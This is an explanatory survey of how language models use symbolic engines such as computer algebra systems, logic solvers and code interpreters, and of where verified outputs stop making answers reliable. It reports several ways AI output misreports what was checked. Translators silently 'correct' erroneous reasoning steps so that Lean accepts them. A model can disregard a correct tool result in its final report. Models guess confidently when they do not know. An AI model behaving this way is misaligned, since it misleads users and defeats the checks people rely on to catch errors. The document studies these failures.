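# Whether verified outputs from symbolic engines make a language model's answers more reliable, and where that gain stops

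## How a language model uses a symbolic engine

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. At each step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and selects one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. This method works well for prose and now for a great deal of mathematics, but it does not guarantee that a long multiplication is correct or that a conclusion follows from its premises.

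A symbolic engine is a program that computes by exact rules. If those rules are sound and correctly implemented, its result is correct for the input it received. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have been connecting language models to symbolic engines, so that a model can send the part of a question that needs exact computation to an engine and base its answer on the result. Models connected in this way usually answer more questions correctly. But whether a user has better grounds for trusting any single answer depends on what happens before and after the engine runs.

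### Kinds of engine

A computer algebra system, such as SageMath, Wolfram Alpha or the Python library SymPy, solves equations, simplifies formulas and integrates functions by fixed procedures. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) contrasts these systems with numerical programs, which work with rounded decimals. An algebra system returns the exact value √2, where a numerical program returns 1.41421356. Exact answers can require a lot of computation, and for some of the standard algorithms the worst-case amount grows doubly exponentially.

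A logic solver takes statements in a formal language and determines whether a conclusion follows from them, or whether any assignment of values makes them all true. A database query engine runs a command, usually in SQL, against stored tables and returns the matching rows or totals. A code interpreter runs a program, most often in Python, and counts as a symbolic engine when it is used to calculate. The interpreter is the most flexible of these tools but offers the weakest guarantee, because it executes a program exactly as written even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

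Language models were first connected to symbolic engines because of their arithmetic errors. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) observed that models often broke a word problem into the right steps and then miscalculated. It tested this by replacing one number in each of a set of grade-school problems with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 65.6% of the original problems and 23.1% of the altered ones when it reasoned in words. When it wrote a program and left the calculation to Python, it solved 72.0% and 61.2%. *PAL* also compared 25 of the worded solutions across the two versions and found nearly identical reasoning in 16, so arithmetic was the main cause of the failures.

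Models are much better than they were in Codex's time, and would now get many of those sums right. But weak arithmetic is not the only reason to want exactness. Researchers have also trained neural networks to do algebra directly, such as integration. Shafiq and colleagues point out that even an exceptional network of this sort will sometimes be wrong, whereas most people use computer algebra because its results are guaranteed to be exact.

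### From question to answer

A language model that uses a symbolic engine answers a question in three steps. In the translation step, the model turns the user's question into a query, which is the formal input that the engine accepts (an equation, a formula, a program or a database command). The engine then computes a result, called the engine output. In the reporting step, the model turns the engine output into the answer that the user reads.

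A problem in *PAL* shows what passes between the steps. Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each; how much does she have left? The query is a short program that stores 23, 5 and 3 under suitable names, multiplies the last two and subtracts the product from the first. The engine output is only the number 8, and the report is "Olivia has 8 dollars left." Python receives only the program, not the story, so if the model had written 32 for 23, the interpreter would have returned 17 without raising an error.

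*Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) similarly attributes unreliability to the code, which the model writes by a probabilistic process, or to a badly posed problem, rather than to the ordinary interpreter that executes the code. This account omits the last step, in which the model reports the result to the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) includes that step, dividing the process into formalization, decision and narration. Some solvers return a certificate with their output, which is evidence that a separate, simpler program can check. Huang and Deng stress that the certificate covers the formula, not the sentence the user finally sees. Any output that a sound procedure computed or an independent check confirmed has the same limit, because it is verified only as an answer to the query the engine received.

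In current systems the three steps usually form a loop. Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, gave fifteen AI systems access to SageMath for 133 problems drawn from research mathematics. The model writes code, an isolated environment runs it, and the model's next step depends on the output or error message it receives, with at most 15 tool calls per problem. The model can also look up SageMath's current documentation, because models tend to use outdated function names. Every system solved more problems with the tools than without, by 9.7 percentage points on average. Instead of translating the whole question into one query, the model may compute a few small cases, look for a pattern and test a guess. A misread output can then affect every later query.

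### The early systems

*PAL* (program-aided language models) had almost no reporting step, because whatever the program returned was the answer. It showed the model a few worked examples that paired each line of reasoning with a line of code, and the model then wrote a program for the new question. Because a program has to specify its steps in order, the model still had to work out the order of the calculation, which is often the hard part of a problem with several unknowns.

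*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for the model to plan the solution steps. The model writes down only what the problem states, as a set of constraints, and the solver Z3 finds values that satisfy them. Given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, with x − 2 as the quantity wanted, Z3 finds x = 2 and y = 1 and returns 0. The model doesn't have to specify which equation to rearrange first. Ye and colleagues describe the answer as correct "with respect to the parsed specification", meaning that it is correct if the model wrote down the right constraints.

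*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) presented the full three-step chain and named the stages problem formulation, symbolic reasoning and result interpretation. It used four different solvers for four families of logic problem. In a puzzle about five books on a shelf, each book's position is a variable from 1 to 5, and "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes the condition that the blue book's number is greater than the yellow book's. If a solver rejects a query with an error message, the model uses the message to revise the query. The difficulty of result interpretation depends on the output. A fixed rule can turn a proof into the word "true", but if the output assigns 1 to a convertible, 2 to a tractor and 3 to a minivan, interpreting it requires working out that 1 stands for the oldest vehicle.

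In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the model translated premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". The prover Prover9 then returned True, False or Uncertain, and a majority vote over ten separate translations decided the answer. One example shows how a translation can lose information. The premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The model's formulas left out that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book. Without those facts, the formulas did not imply that Harry gained knowledge, so Prover9 correctly returned Uncertain.

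As Huang and Deng note, *Logic-LM*, *LINC* and *SatLM* all scored the final outcome and assumed that any remaining errors came from the translation; none measured whether the reporting step was faithful to the solver's result. Later designs have also focused mostly on the query. *SymCode* (2025) has the model write its entire reasoning as a SymPy program and correct it using the interpreter's error messages. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe that a query may fail to run, or may run but encode the wrong meaning. Error messages help only with the first problem. Their system therefore generates many queries for one puzzle, discards those for which the solver finds no admissible answer or more than one, and takes a vote among the rest.

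### Accuracy and trustworthiness

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. To be trustworthy in the sense used here, a system should also make errors that are rare and easy to see. Its stated confidence should match its performance, a reader should be able to trace its answer to a computation, and it should give no answer when it cannot support one.

The gap between the two can be very wide. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on short factual questions, with no engine involved. The o4-mini model answered 24% of them correctly, and GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong 75% of the time, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and was wrong on 26%.

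*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary tests discourage abstention, or declining to answer. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, guessing can only raise the score. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the two models above score −51 and −4 per hundred questions, which reverses their order. The size of the penalty also determines how sure a system should be before it answers. If an error loses three points and a correct answer earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

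To apply such a rule, a system needs a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates calibration from discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but those figures don't help anyone decide which answers to check. The paper also counts consistency across repeated runs and robustness to rewording as parts of reliability. In its tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

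Some symbolic engines can expose a bad query. On a set of expert-written logic problems, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with *LINC*, which uses a theorem prover, and 75.3% when it reasoned in words, a difference that could easily be chance. When GPT-4 answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time with the prover and 81% without. But with the prover it correctly identified only 60% of the cases that really were True or False, compared with 75% without, because a translation that drops a fact tends to produce Uncertain and seldom a false claim. Uncertain is not an abstention in this test, since it asserts that the premises leave the matter open, but a mistaken Uncertain is still safer than a mistaken True for a user deciding whether to act on the answer.

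In *SatLM*, Ye and colleagues' system sometimes declined to answer. A Python interpreter stops only when a program fails to run, while the Z3 solver also detects constraints that contradict each other or allow several answers. On word problems that call for systems of equations, the solver version answered 90.0% of the questions and got 77.1% of those right, while the program-writing approach answered 95.8% and got 45.2% of those right. The solver version was much more accurate and flagged more of its failures, but it still returned a wrong answer with no warning on 20.6% of all the questions, about twice the share it declined to answer. In these silent errors, the constraints were consistent and had a single solution, but they described a different problem.

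With a strong enough model, the only benefit of a solver may be traceability. Ni and colleagues report that Kimi-K2.5, a recent Chinese model, solved 95.65% of a set of law-school admission puzzles by reasoning in words and 95.43% with their solver-based method. The solver did not improve accuracy on these puzzles, but it left queries that another person could inspect and run again.

### One equation, three failures

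In the equation √(x + 6) = x, the root sign denotes the non-negative root, so x cannot be negative. The usual first step is to square both sides, which drops this condition and gives x + 6 = x², or (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0. The candidates are therefore 3 and −2. Substituting them into the original equation shows that 3 is the only solution, because √9 is 3, but √4 is 2, not −2.

Suppose a user asks for all solutions of √(x + 6) = x, and the model sends the engine the squared equation, x + 6 = x². The engine correctly solves that equation and returns −2 and 3. The model reports both, although −2 does not solve the original equation. The error occurred in translation, because the query was not faithful to the user's question. A faithful query would have kept the root or added the condition that x is at least 0. Checking the engine's work would not reveal the error, since a second algebra system would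 return the same solutions, and substituting −2 into the squared equation gives 4 on both sides. Someone would find the error only by checking the solutions against the equation the user typed.

Now suppose the model sends the original equation and receives the single solution 3, but still reports −2 and 3, perhaps because it had squared the equation in its own working and kept both candidates. The user sees the same wrong answer as before, and an accuracy test would again score it zero. We can distinguish the cases by checking the record of the tool call, because here the model received the correct result and disregarded it when reporting its answer.

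In the remaining case, the query is again faithful, but the tool is faulty and returns −2 without an error message, and the model passes this result on. The output was never verified, and substituting −2 into the query would have exposed the error without the engine. A rule that the model should always defer to the tool would have prevented the failure in which the model added −2 to a correct result, but here it guarantees a wrong answer.

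## What a verified output guarantees and how much it improves accuracy

The evidence that an output is correct for its query varies a good deal between engines, and in some cases the user has little evidence beyond the engine's reputation.

### What "verified" means for each engine

Logic solvers provide the most evidence. When Z3 finds that a set of constraints is satisfiable, it can return values that make every constraint true, which serve as a certificate. In the earlier example with x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, anyone can confirm the values 2 and 1 with one addition and one subtraction, without knowing how Z3 found them. The verdict "unsatisfiable" is harder to certify, because finding one set of values that fails doesn't prove that every set fails. The certificate must be a proof, a chain of small steps from the constraints to a contradiction, which a simple program can check. Such proofs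 can be very long, and a system that calls a solver in its default mode often receives only the verdict.

A computer algebra system usually returns only an expression, which the user can sometimes check more easily than compute. For example, differentiating an antiderivative should give back the original function, and multiplying out the factors of a polynomial should give back the polynomial. For a definite integral or the determinant of a large matrix, often the only check is to compute the result again by a different method.

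Even testing whether two expressions are equal can be difficult. To score the answers in their SageMath experiment, Snopov and Magai had SymPy subtract each answer from the reference answer and simplify the difference, which should give zero if the two are equal. SymPy accepted 39.2% of the 3,990 answers. A panel of three language models judged the rest and accepted another 747, nearly all of them equivalent expressions in a different form. A result of zero is therefore good evidence that two expressions are equal, but SymPy may fail to simplify the difference to zero even when they are.

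A database query engine returns an exact result for the rows stored when the query runs. If one shop uploads its March sales late, a query for the company's March revenue before they arrive returns a total that is too low. A second database program would return the same total from the same rows.

If a program in a code interpreter estimates a one-in-a-billion probability from a million random trials, it will almost certainly output zero, and no error message will appear.

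*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) classifies checking methods by the source of their standard of correctness. Comparing a result with a known correct answer provides "gold" ground truth. Recomputing the result with an interpreter or an algebra system provides only "silver" ground truth, because it shows that the calculation is reproducible but not that it answers the question.

### Bugs in the engines

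All of this assumes that the engine works correctly. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2014), in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, describe a case in which it did not. They were looking for counterexamples to their own conjectures about determinants, and they used only whole numbers to rule out rounding errors. One of them found apparent counterexamples in Mathematica, but another checked them in Maple, a competing system, and found that they were not counterexamples. Mathematica then produced "counterexamples" to a theorem that Karlin and Szegő had proved in 1961, and it returned different outputs for the same input.

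To isolate the fault, they built 14-by-14 matrices of very large integers and had Mathematica compute the same determinant twice. In their printed example, the two results were about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. The true determinant is about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶², so both results had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude. Someone who computed the determinant only once would have had no particular reason to doubt the result.

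In a 2014 forum thread named after the article, Daniel Lichtblau of Wolfram Research explained that a typing mistake had hidden a deeper problem, which Mathematica 10.0.2 corrected. Earlier versions had used a slower method without this problem.

Durán and colleagues advise anyone without an easier check to run the computation in at least two algebra systems. This is sensible, and it is how they caught the error, but agreement between two systems doesn't prove that the answer is correct. In another example from their article, Mathematica and Maple both returned zero for the integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| with x and y each running from 0 to 1, although the integrand is positive almost everywhere. Lichtblau obtained the correct value, 4/π, by telling Mathematica the range of the outer variable.

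To address another faulty integral in the article, Wolfram's developers changed a test version of Mathematica to return it unevaluated, which amounts to abstaining. But the change also removed correct answers to closely related integrals.

More recent reports suggest that such faults are still fairly easy to find. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (2022) tested a standard library of formulas against computer algebra systems and found several apparent errors in Mathematica. The developers confirmed some as bugs, while others came from the testing method. In *AI-assisted SymPy audit*, Ernest (2026) reports that a group of students used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to examine parts of SymPy and found many relatively simple correctness issues, which people then verified. SymPy is the engine in *SymCode* and many similar systems.

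*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes an algebra library with a routine that failed on the examples in its own documentation. The mathematicians noticed because their rule was to test every new tool on a problem with a known answer first. By following the same rule, they also found a sign error in their own input that had spoiled two days of output.

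An engine may also return no answer, and engines differ widely in how often this happens. *Computer Algebra Independent Differential Equations Tests* (2025), a privately run test site, tested three systems on 25,416 differential equations in October 2025. Maple solved 96.1%, Mathematica 94.9% and SymPy 70.6%.

Computer scientists look for bugs in logic solvers by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and contradictions. The tool in *Once4All* (2025) takes formulas that have exposed bugs before, replaces parts of them with new terms, and runs the results through two such solvers, Z3 and cvc5. If one solver returns "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable", the tool substitutes the values that the first solver found into the formula. If those values satisfy it, the "unsatisfiable" verdict was wrong.

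About ten million test formulas led to 45 bug reports, and the solvers' developers confirmed 43 of them. Of the 45, 35 were crashes, which a user would notice. In six cases the solver was right that a solution existed but returned values that did not satisfy the formula. The other four were soundness bugs, in which the verdict was wrong. Three of the Z3 bugs had been present for more than six years.

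Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, ran a similar search for six months on 27 programs and reported 20 bugs each in Z3 and cvc5, one in the database engine DuckDB and none in SQLite. Z3 wrongly returned "satisfiable" for a formula that reduces to 12 = b × (a ÷ 0.57936), where a and b are whole numbers. No whole numbers satisfy it, because their product would have to be 6.95232. Z3 also returned values for a and b, so anyone who put them into the formula would have found the error. A wrong "unsatisfiable" would have come with no values to check.

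*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues for treating such tools as critical software, since a defect can undermine the guarantees they exist to provide, but a footnote expresses some doubt about how dangerous their bugs are. The results of *Once4All* support that doubt. Only 727 of its ten million formulas, or about one in 14,000, triggered a bug, even though it started from formulas that had caused trouble before and tested the newest development versions. Fuzzing misses any error that both solvers share, so this is not a true error rate. But for ordinary queries to a mature solver, a bug is probably a much rarer cause of wrong answers than a bad query. I expect the difference to be smaller for symbolic integration in a computer algebra system.

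### Correctness and completeness

The equation x³ = 9x has the solutions 0, 3 and −3. If a model reports only x = 3, substitution gives 27 on both sides, so the answer passes. The check tests only the reported value, so it cannot show that 0 and −3 are missing. Both are easy to lose, because dividing the equation by x removes 0 and taking only the positive root of x² = 9 removes −3.

To detect the omission, a program has to compare whole solution sets. Moving everything to one side of the original equation and factoring gives x(x − 3)(x + 3) = 0. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the only solutions are −3, 0 and 3. An algebra system that solves the equation returns {−3, 0, 3}, which does not match the model's set, {3}.

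Yin defines an answer as correct if every candidate the system proposes satisfies the condition in the question, and as complete if every value that satisfies the condition is among the candidates. Neither property implies the other. For x³ = 9x, the set {3} is correct but incomplete, and {−3, 0, 3, 5} is complete but incorrect. Users who see the word "verified" will often assume both, although substitution establishes only correctness.

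In one of Yin's own tests, the system had to find every value of a parameter a for which a function's maximum on an interval equals 3. The correct values were 0 and 2. The system proposed only 2, which passed the substitution check. Comparing the proposal with SymPy's full solution set revealed the missing 0.

A checker that tests many points instead of one can still pass a wrong answer. In a run of 20 problems, Yin's checker sampled values and passed three wrong answers, each time because the missing value or gap lay between the sampled points. A denser sample makes such misses less likely, but it always leaves some values untested.

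An engine can guarantee completeness only for the class of problems its method fully covers. Yin argues that the system's designer should define this class in advance by the form of the input, for example as polynomial equations with real coefficients and degree at most four. The claim of completeness is circular if the designer instead defines the class as whatever the solver manages to solve. Questions about the outside world have no such class. For example, a database engine can return every matching row, but it cannot establish that the table contains every matching customer.

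### A checked pipeline that scored lower

Yin built a mathematics pipeline around these checks. A language model splits a problem into subproblems and solves them, a program based on SymPy checks the solutions, and the pipeline combines them into a final answer. The checker passed all 42 unit tests that Yin designed for it. On a set of 20 problems, the full pipeline scored 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the language model alone scored 20 every time.

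Most of the trouble came from how the model divided up the problems. SymPy would correctly check a subproblem that was the wrong one to solve, or the pipeline would change the answer while combining the parts, after the checks had passed. The checks did catch some errors. In one problem, the model gave the discriminant of a quadratic as 16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4 and corrected it after one round of feedback. In another, a check on the final answer caught the interval [−1, 1], which should have been [0, 1].

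Yin suggests that such a pipeline helps by making errors reportable, even when it does not make them rarer. This is plausible, but Yin acknowledges not measuring it. Yin didn't count how many real errors the checks flagged or how many false alarms they raised, and a checker with enough false alarms would be worse than none. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from a single author, 20 problems and one family of models. Because the bare model had a perfect score, the pipeline could only match it or do worse. The result is still a useful warning, because the answers got worse even though the checking program worked as designed.

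### The ceiling on accuracy

A little probability explains how this can happen. If the query is faithful, the engine output is right and the report is faithful, then the answer is right. An answer can also be right by another path, when one error cancels another. The overall chance of a right answer is therefore

P(right) = P(faithful query) × P(right output, given a faithful query) × P(faithful report, given both) + P(right despite an error).

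The formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, since each factor is conditional on the steps before it. This matters because a confusing question may well make errors more likely in both the query and the report.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of queries are faithful, that the engine returns the right output for 99.9% of those, and that the model reports 98% of the right outputs faithfully. The product is 0.90 × 0.999 × 0.98, or about 0.881. The table shows how this product changes when one step improves and the others stay the same.

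| Change | Chance that all three steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.881 |
| The engine never makes an error | 0.882 |
| Half as many reporting errors | 0.890 |
| Half as many query errors | 0.930 |

Replacing a very good engine with a perfect one gains about a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the query errors gains nearly five points. If the engine were bad enough, improving it would gain more than halving the query errors, but with a mature engine almost all the room for improvement is in the language model's steps. The product cannot exceed the share of faithful queries, 0.90 here, however good the other two steps become.

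Working in a loop can lower this ceiling or help a system get above it. If an answer depends on five queries in a row, and each has a 98% chance of being faithful given that the earlier ones were, all five are faithful only about 90% of the time. But a loop also gives the model chances to recover, which the last term of the formula captures. In the example of √(x + 6) = x, a model that sent the engine the squared equation could still substitute both solutions into the original, discard −2 and report the right answer. If the model corrected 30% of the cases in which some step had failed, the total would rise from 0.881 to 0.917. The size of this term depends on how often models question what an engine returns, and they often accept faulty outputs.

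The formula also indicates when an engine is worth using. At 0.881, with no rescues, the engine would add 18 points to the score of a model that gets 70% of the questions right alone. A model that gets 95% right alone would lose about seven points if it had to send every question through the engine. Yin's pipeline was in that position because its bare model made no errors on the test set.

### Early tests with GPT-4

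Measured gains are harder to interpret than the formula suggests, partly because some of the best-known tests had no proper baseline. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2025) report a test from the summer of 2023, when OpenAI had just begun to let GPT-4 call outside programs. They wrote 105 original science and mathematics problems in three sets. The "arbitrary numerical" problems were fairly tedious calculations, such as the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega. The "motivated numerical" problems were calculations of more natural interest, and the "calculation-free" problems needed general knowledge and some spatial reasoning but no arithmetic.

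Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, ran the same problems on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had stopped supporting the plug-ins in April 2024.

| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha (2023) | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter (2023) | o1-preview (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical (32) | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-free (53) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
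| Motivated numerical (20) | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Random guessing would have scored about 22.6 on the calculation-free set, and the versions with plug-ins did not score far above that. Davis and Aaronson were confident that either plug-in made GPT-4 significantly stronger, but they ran few tests of GPT-4 alone and acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence for the claim. They also mention SciBench, a larger study from the same summer, in which Wang and colleagues wrote their own prompts for connecting GPT models to Wolfram and found that these prompts lowered performance. The effect of an engine apparently depended a good deal on how the model was connected to it.

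Many of the failures that Davis and Aaronson describe are "interface" failures, in which GPT-4 failed to use an engine that could have helped. In a question about sorting historical events, GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it could give the date without any tool. In another problem, Wolfram Alpha returned the right distance in metres, but GPT-4 failed to convert it to astronomical units in eight further calls. A correct probability came back as an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator, but GPT-4 neither estimated its size nor requested a decimal, so the result was of no use.

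GPT-4 also misjudged when to call an engine. It sent Wolfram Alpha the formula F = m × a, asked for F, and received "a m". For a compound-interest problem that needed only a short Python loop, it worked through the years in words without calling Code Interpreter and got the answer wrong. For another problem, it used Code Interpreter to estimate a tiny probability by random simulation, which requires an enormous number of trials to work.

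By 2024, a better model had made much more difference to scores than the plug-ins had. o1-preview beat both earlier systems on all three sets and more than doubled their scores on the arbitrary numerical problems. However, Davis never states outright that o1-preview had no code tool, and the model may have seen some of the problems in training, because they and their answers had been on the web since August 2023. Even so, the retest suggests that many of the problems had been hard for GPT-4 because it could not set them up, which an engine helps with only indirectly.

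### A comparison on recent models

The SageMath experiment has the baseline that the plug-in tests lacked, because Snopov and Magai ran every system both with and without tools. The average gain of 9.7 percentage points conceals a wide spread:

| System | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 33.1% | 48.9% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% | 7.5 |
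| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 7.5 |

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gained 15.3 points on average, and closed models gained 6.5. Closed models started higher and had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, because tools removed nearly half of Qwen's failures (27.8 of 57.9 points) and less than a quarter of GPT-5.5's (7.5 of 32.3). Presumably the strongest models could already do much of the computation, so more of the problems they failed were difficult for other reasons.

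The tool-use records fit this interpretation. GPT-5.5 and the Claude Opus models typically finished within three or four rounds, and Snopov and Magai think these models used SageMath mainly to check answers they had already reached by reasoning. DeepSeek 3.2 used all 15 of its allowed calls on 90 of the 133 problems, apparently to search for a solution by computation.

Models with low starting scores didn't always gain much. Grok 4.3 started at about 39%, close to Qwen, but gained only 3.8 points, largely because it kept writing code with syntax errors. Kimi 2.7 called SageMath 1,421 times and gained 1.5 points. In terms of the formula, these models often failed to write a query that would run, let alone a faithful one.

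The gain also varied by field. Averaged over the systems, the solve rate in combinatorics rose from 41% to 60%, which makes sense because a program can often enumerate all the cases. In number theory, it rose 4.5 points from 70%. In probability, nearly every model solved the same eight of nine problems with or without tools, so there was almost no room for improvement.

No system got above 44% in group theory, although SageMath supports it well and there was plenty of room for improvement. The gains came from weaker models catching up with stronger ones. An engine can carry out a computation in group theory, but the model still has to work out which computation would settle the question. Tools also did some harm, since four of the 133 problems were solved only by systems without them.

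It is not clear how much of the improvement comes from SageMath itself. The systems with tools also had current documentation, a different prompt and up to 15 rounds of feedback, and Snopov and Magai say the gains cannot be attributed to SageMath alone. These systems also produced between 4.5 and 99 times as much text per problem, so some of the gain may come from working longer. A fairer baseline would give the model without tools a comparable amount of time to reason.

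Each system's gain is a small number of problems. GPT-5.5, for example, solved ten more. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain, because the panel of language models supplied between 23% and 44% of the solutions credited to each system. All fifteen systems improved, which is better evidence than any single system's gain.

An engine can add little accuracy when the bare model makes almost no errors, as with Kimi-K2.5 on the law-school admission puzzles. Yin found the same pattern in programming, using a type checker (a program that detects certain mistakes in code without running it) instead of an algebra system. The bare model solved all 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, and six harder ones Yin wrote to trip it up. The type checker could not improve on that, but it did lead to the repair of one program, written under a different prompt, whose error the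 test suite had missed.

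## Translating a question into logic or algebra

Unless errors happen to cancel out, a system can be right only as often as its queries accurately translate the questions. The engine can do little to correct a bad translation because it receives only the query. Suppose a manager asks whether every contractor has signed a safety form, and the model writes a formula that means "some contractor has signed". If only one of several contractors has signed, a logic solver will correctly report that the formula is true, even though the answer to the manager's question is no. The formula itself doesn't reveal the mistake, because it would be correct if the manager had asked whether any contractor had signed.

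Running a query exposes some errors. In optimization problems, for example, *SemOPT* (2026) notes that the solver reveals when a program crashes or has no feasible solution. If a program runs normally, someone has to compare its meaning with the original sentence to find an error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a formal version of this check is circular, because it needs a correct translation to compare against. The same survey reports that more than 96% of the models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, were grammatical, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

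Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read a book, not necessarily the same one, or that they all read the same book, and each meaning has its own formula. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites human audits that found such legitimate alternatives for up to 48% of the sentences in translation datasets. A solver given only one of the formulas will not indicate that the other exists.

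### How translations fail

The least harmful failure is a query that does not run, because the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, often mixed Python with the solver's input language, so its code did not run.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) defines three failures in translations that do run. It studies single steps of mathematical reasoning, such as "a > b and b > c, so a > c", which a model translates into Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a small trusted program can check. Error induction turns a valid step into a false formal statement, silent correction turns an invalid step into a true one, and semantic drift covers every other mismatch in meaning.

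When a translation drops an assumption, it often turns a true statement into a false one. For example, if a, b and c are the three roots of x³ + 3x − 1, then a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. Herald, a model trained to translate into Lean, kept the condition abc = 1 but left out the condition that the three numbers are roots. The resulting statement is false because 1, −1 and −1 also have product 1, but their cubes add up to −1. Someone who used Lean to check this step would reject correct reasoning.

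Silent correction can be obvious. Given the false step 2 × 54 = 118, the specialised translator StepFun wrote 2 × 54 = 108, which Lean accepted. A subtler case involved Qwen Plus, a general-purpose model, which was given the false claim that 1/(n² + 5n + 4) equals 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)). It declared n to be a natural number. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so both sides became 0 and the claim became provable.

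An added assumption can have the same effect. One false step stated that a customer's change is the amount paid plus the total cost. Claude Opus 4.7 entered this equation both as a premise and as the conclusion, which made the statement trivially true. In another case, the premise was 3ˣ = 5 and the false conclusion was 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from a premise that cannot be true.

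Semantic drift is harder to detect, because the formula has the same truth value as the original step. If a model translates the correct statement "the segment is 13 units long" as 13 = 13, the formula is true but doesn't describe the segment. GPT-5.2 made this mistake when the step falsely gave the length as "12 units", translating it as 12 = 12. Under the definitions above, that case counts as silent correction, because a false statement became a true one.

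### How often models repair what they should report

To measure these failures without reference translations, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had judged correct and had GPT-5.2 introduce a subtle error into each. Eight systems translated both versions of every step, and an automated prover then tried to prove and to refute each translation. If the prover proves the translation of a corrupted step, the translator has almost certainly corrected the error, since a panel of language models judged 97.8% of the corruptions effective. The measured rates are lower bounds because the method cannot detect semantic drift and does not penalize a system for translations that the prover can neither prove nor refute.

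All four specialised translators silently corrected many errors. One of them, Goedel, was the least likely to make a valid step false, but on the three harder datasets it was also the most likely to make an invalid step true. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training these models to produce provable statements. When a simple program introduced the errors, for example by changing the last number in a step, Goedel's translations of corrupted steps were provable 9 to 11 percentage points more often on the harder datasets. Presumably cruder errors are easier to spot and fix.

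The four general-purpose models corrected fewer errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more faithful overall than Goedel on every dataset. Their prompt told them not to correct mistakes and included two false statements translated exactly as written, which may explain part of the difference.

Repairing errors helps someone who wants a theorem proved, but it is a serious fault in a system that checks reasoning, because the check is supposed to find those errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes this fault in a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the tool unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but on 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. Lean could not compile the step as written, so the tool revised the translation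 until it compiled, which fixed the student's mistake.

### Programs that run and programs that are right

For this step, researchers often report the execution rate, which is the share of questions for which the system produces a program that runs, and the accuracy among the programs that run. If the system gives no answer when nothing runs, its overall accuracy is the product of the two. On the law-school admission puzzles, for example, *Logic-LM* with GPT-4 had an execution rate of 32.6% and was right on 60.0% of the puzzles where its program ran, so it solved 19.6% overall.

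Ni and colleagues tested how much error messages help by varying how many times GPT-4o could use them to repair a single program for each of these puzzles:

| Repairs allowed | Execution rate | Accuracy among programs that run | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

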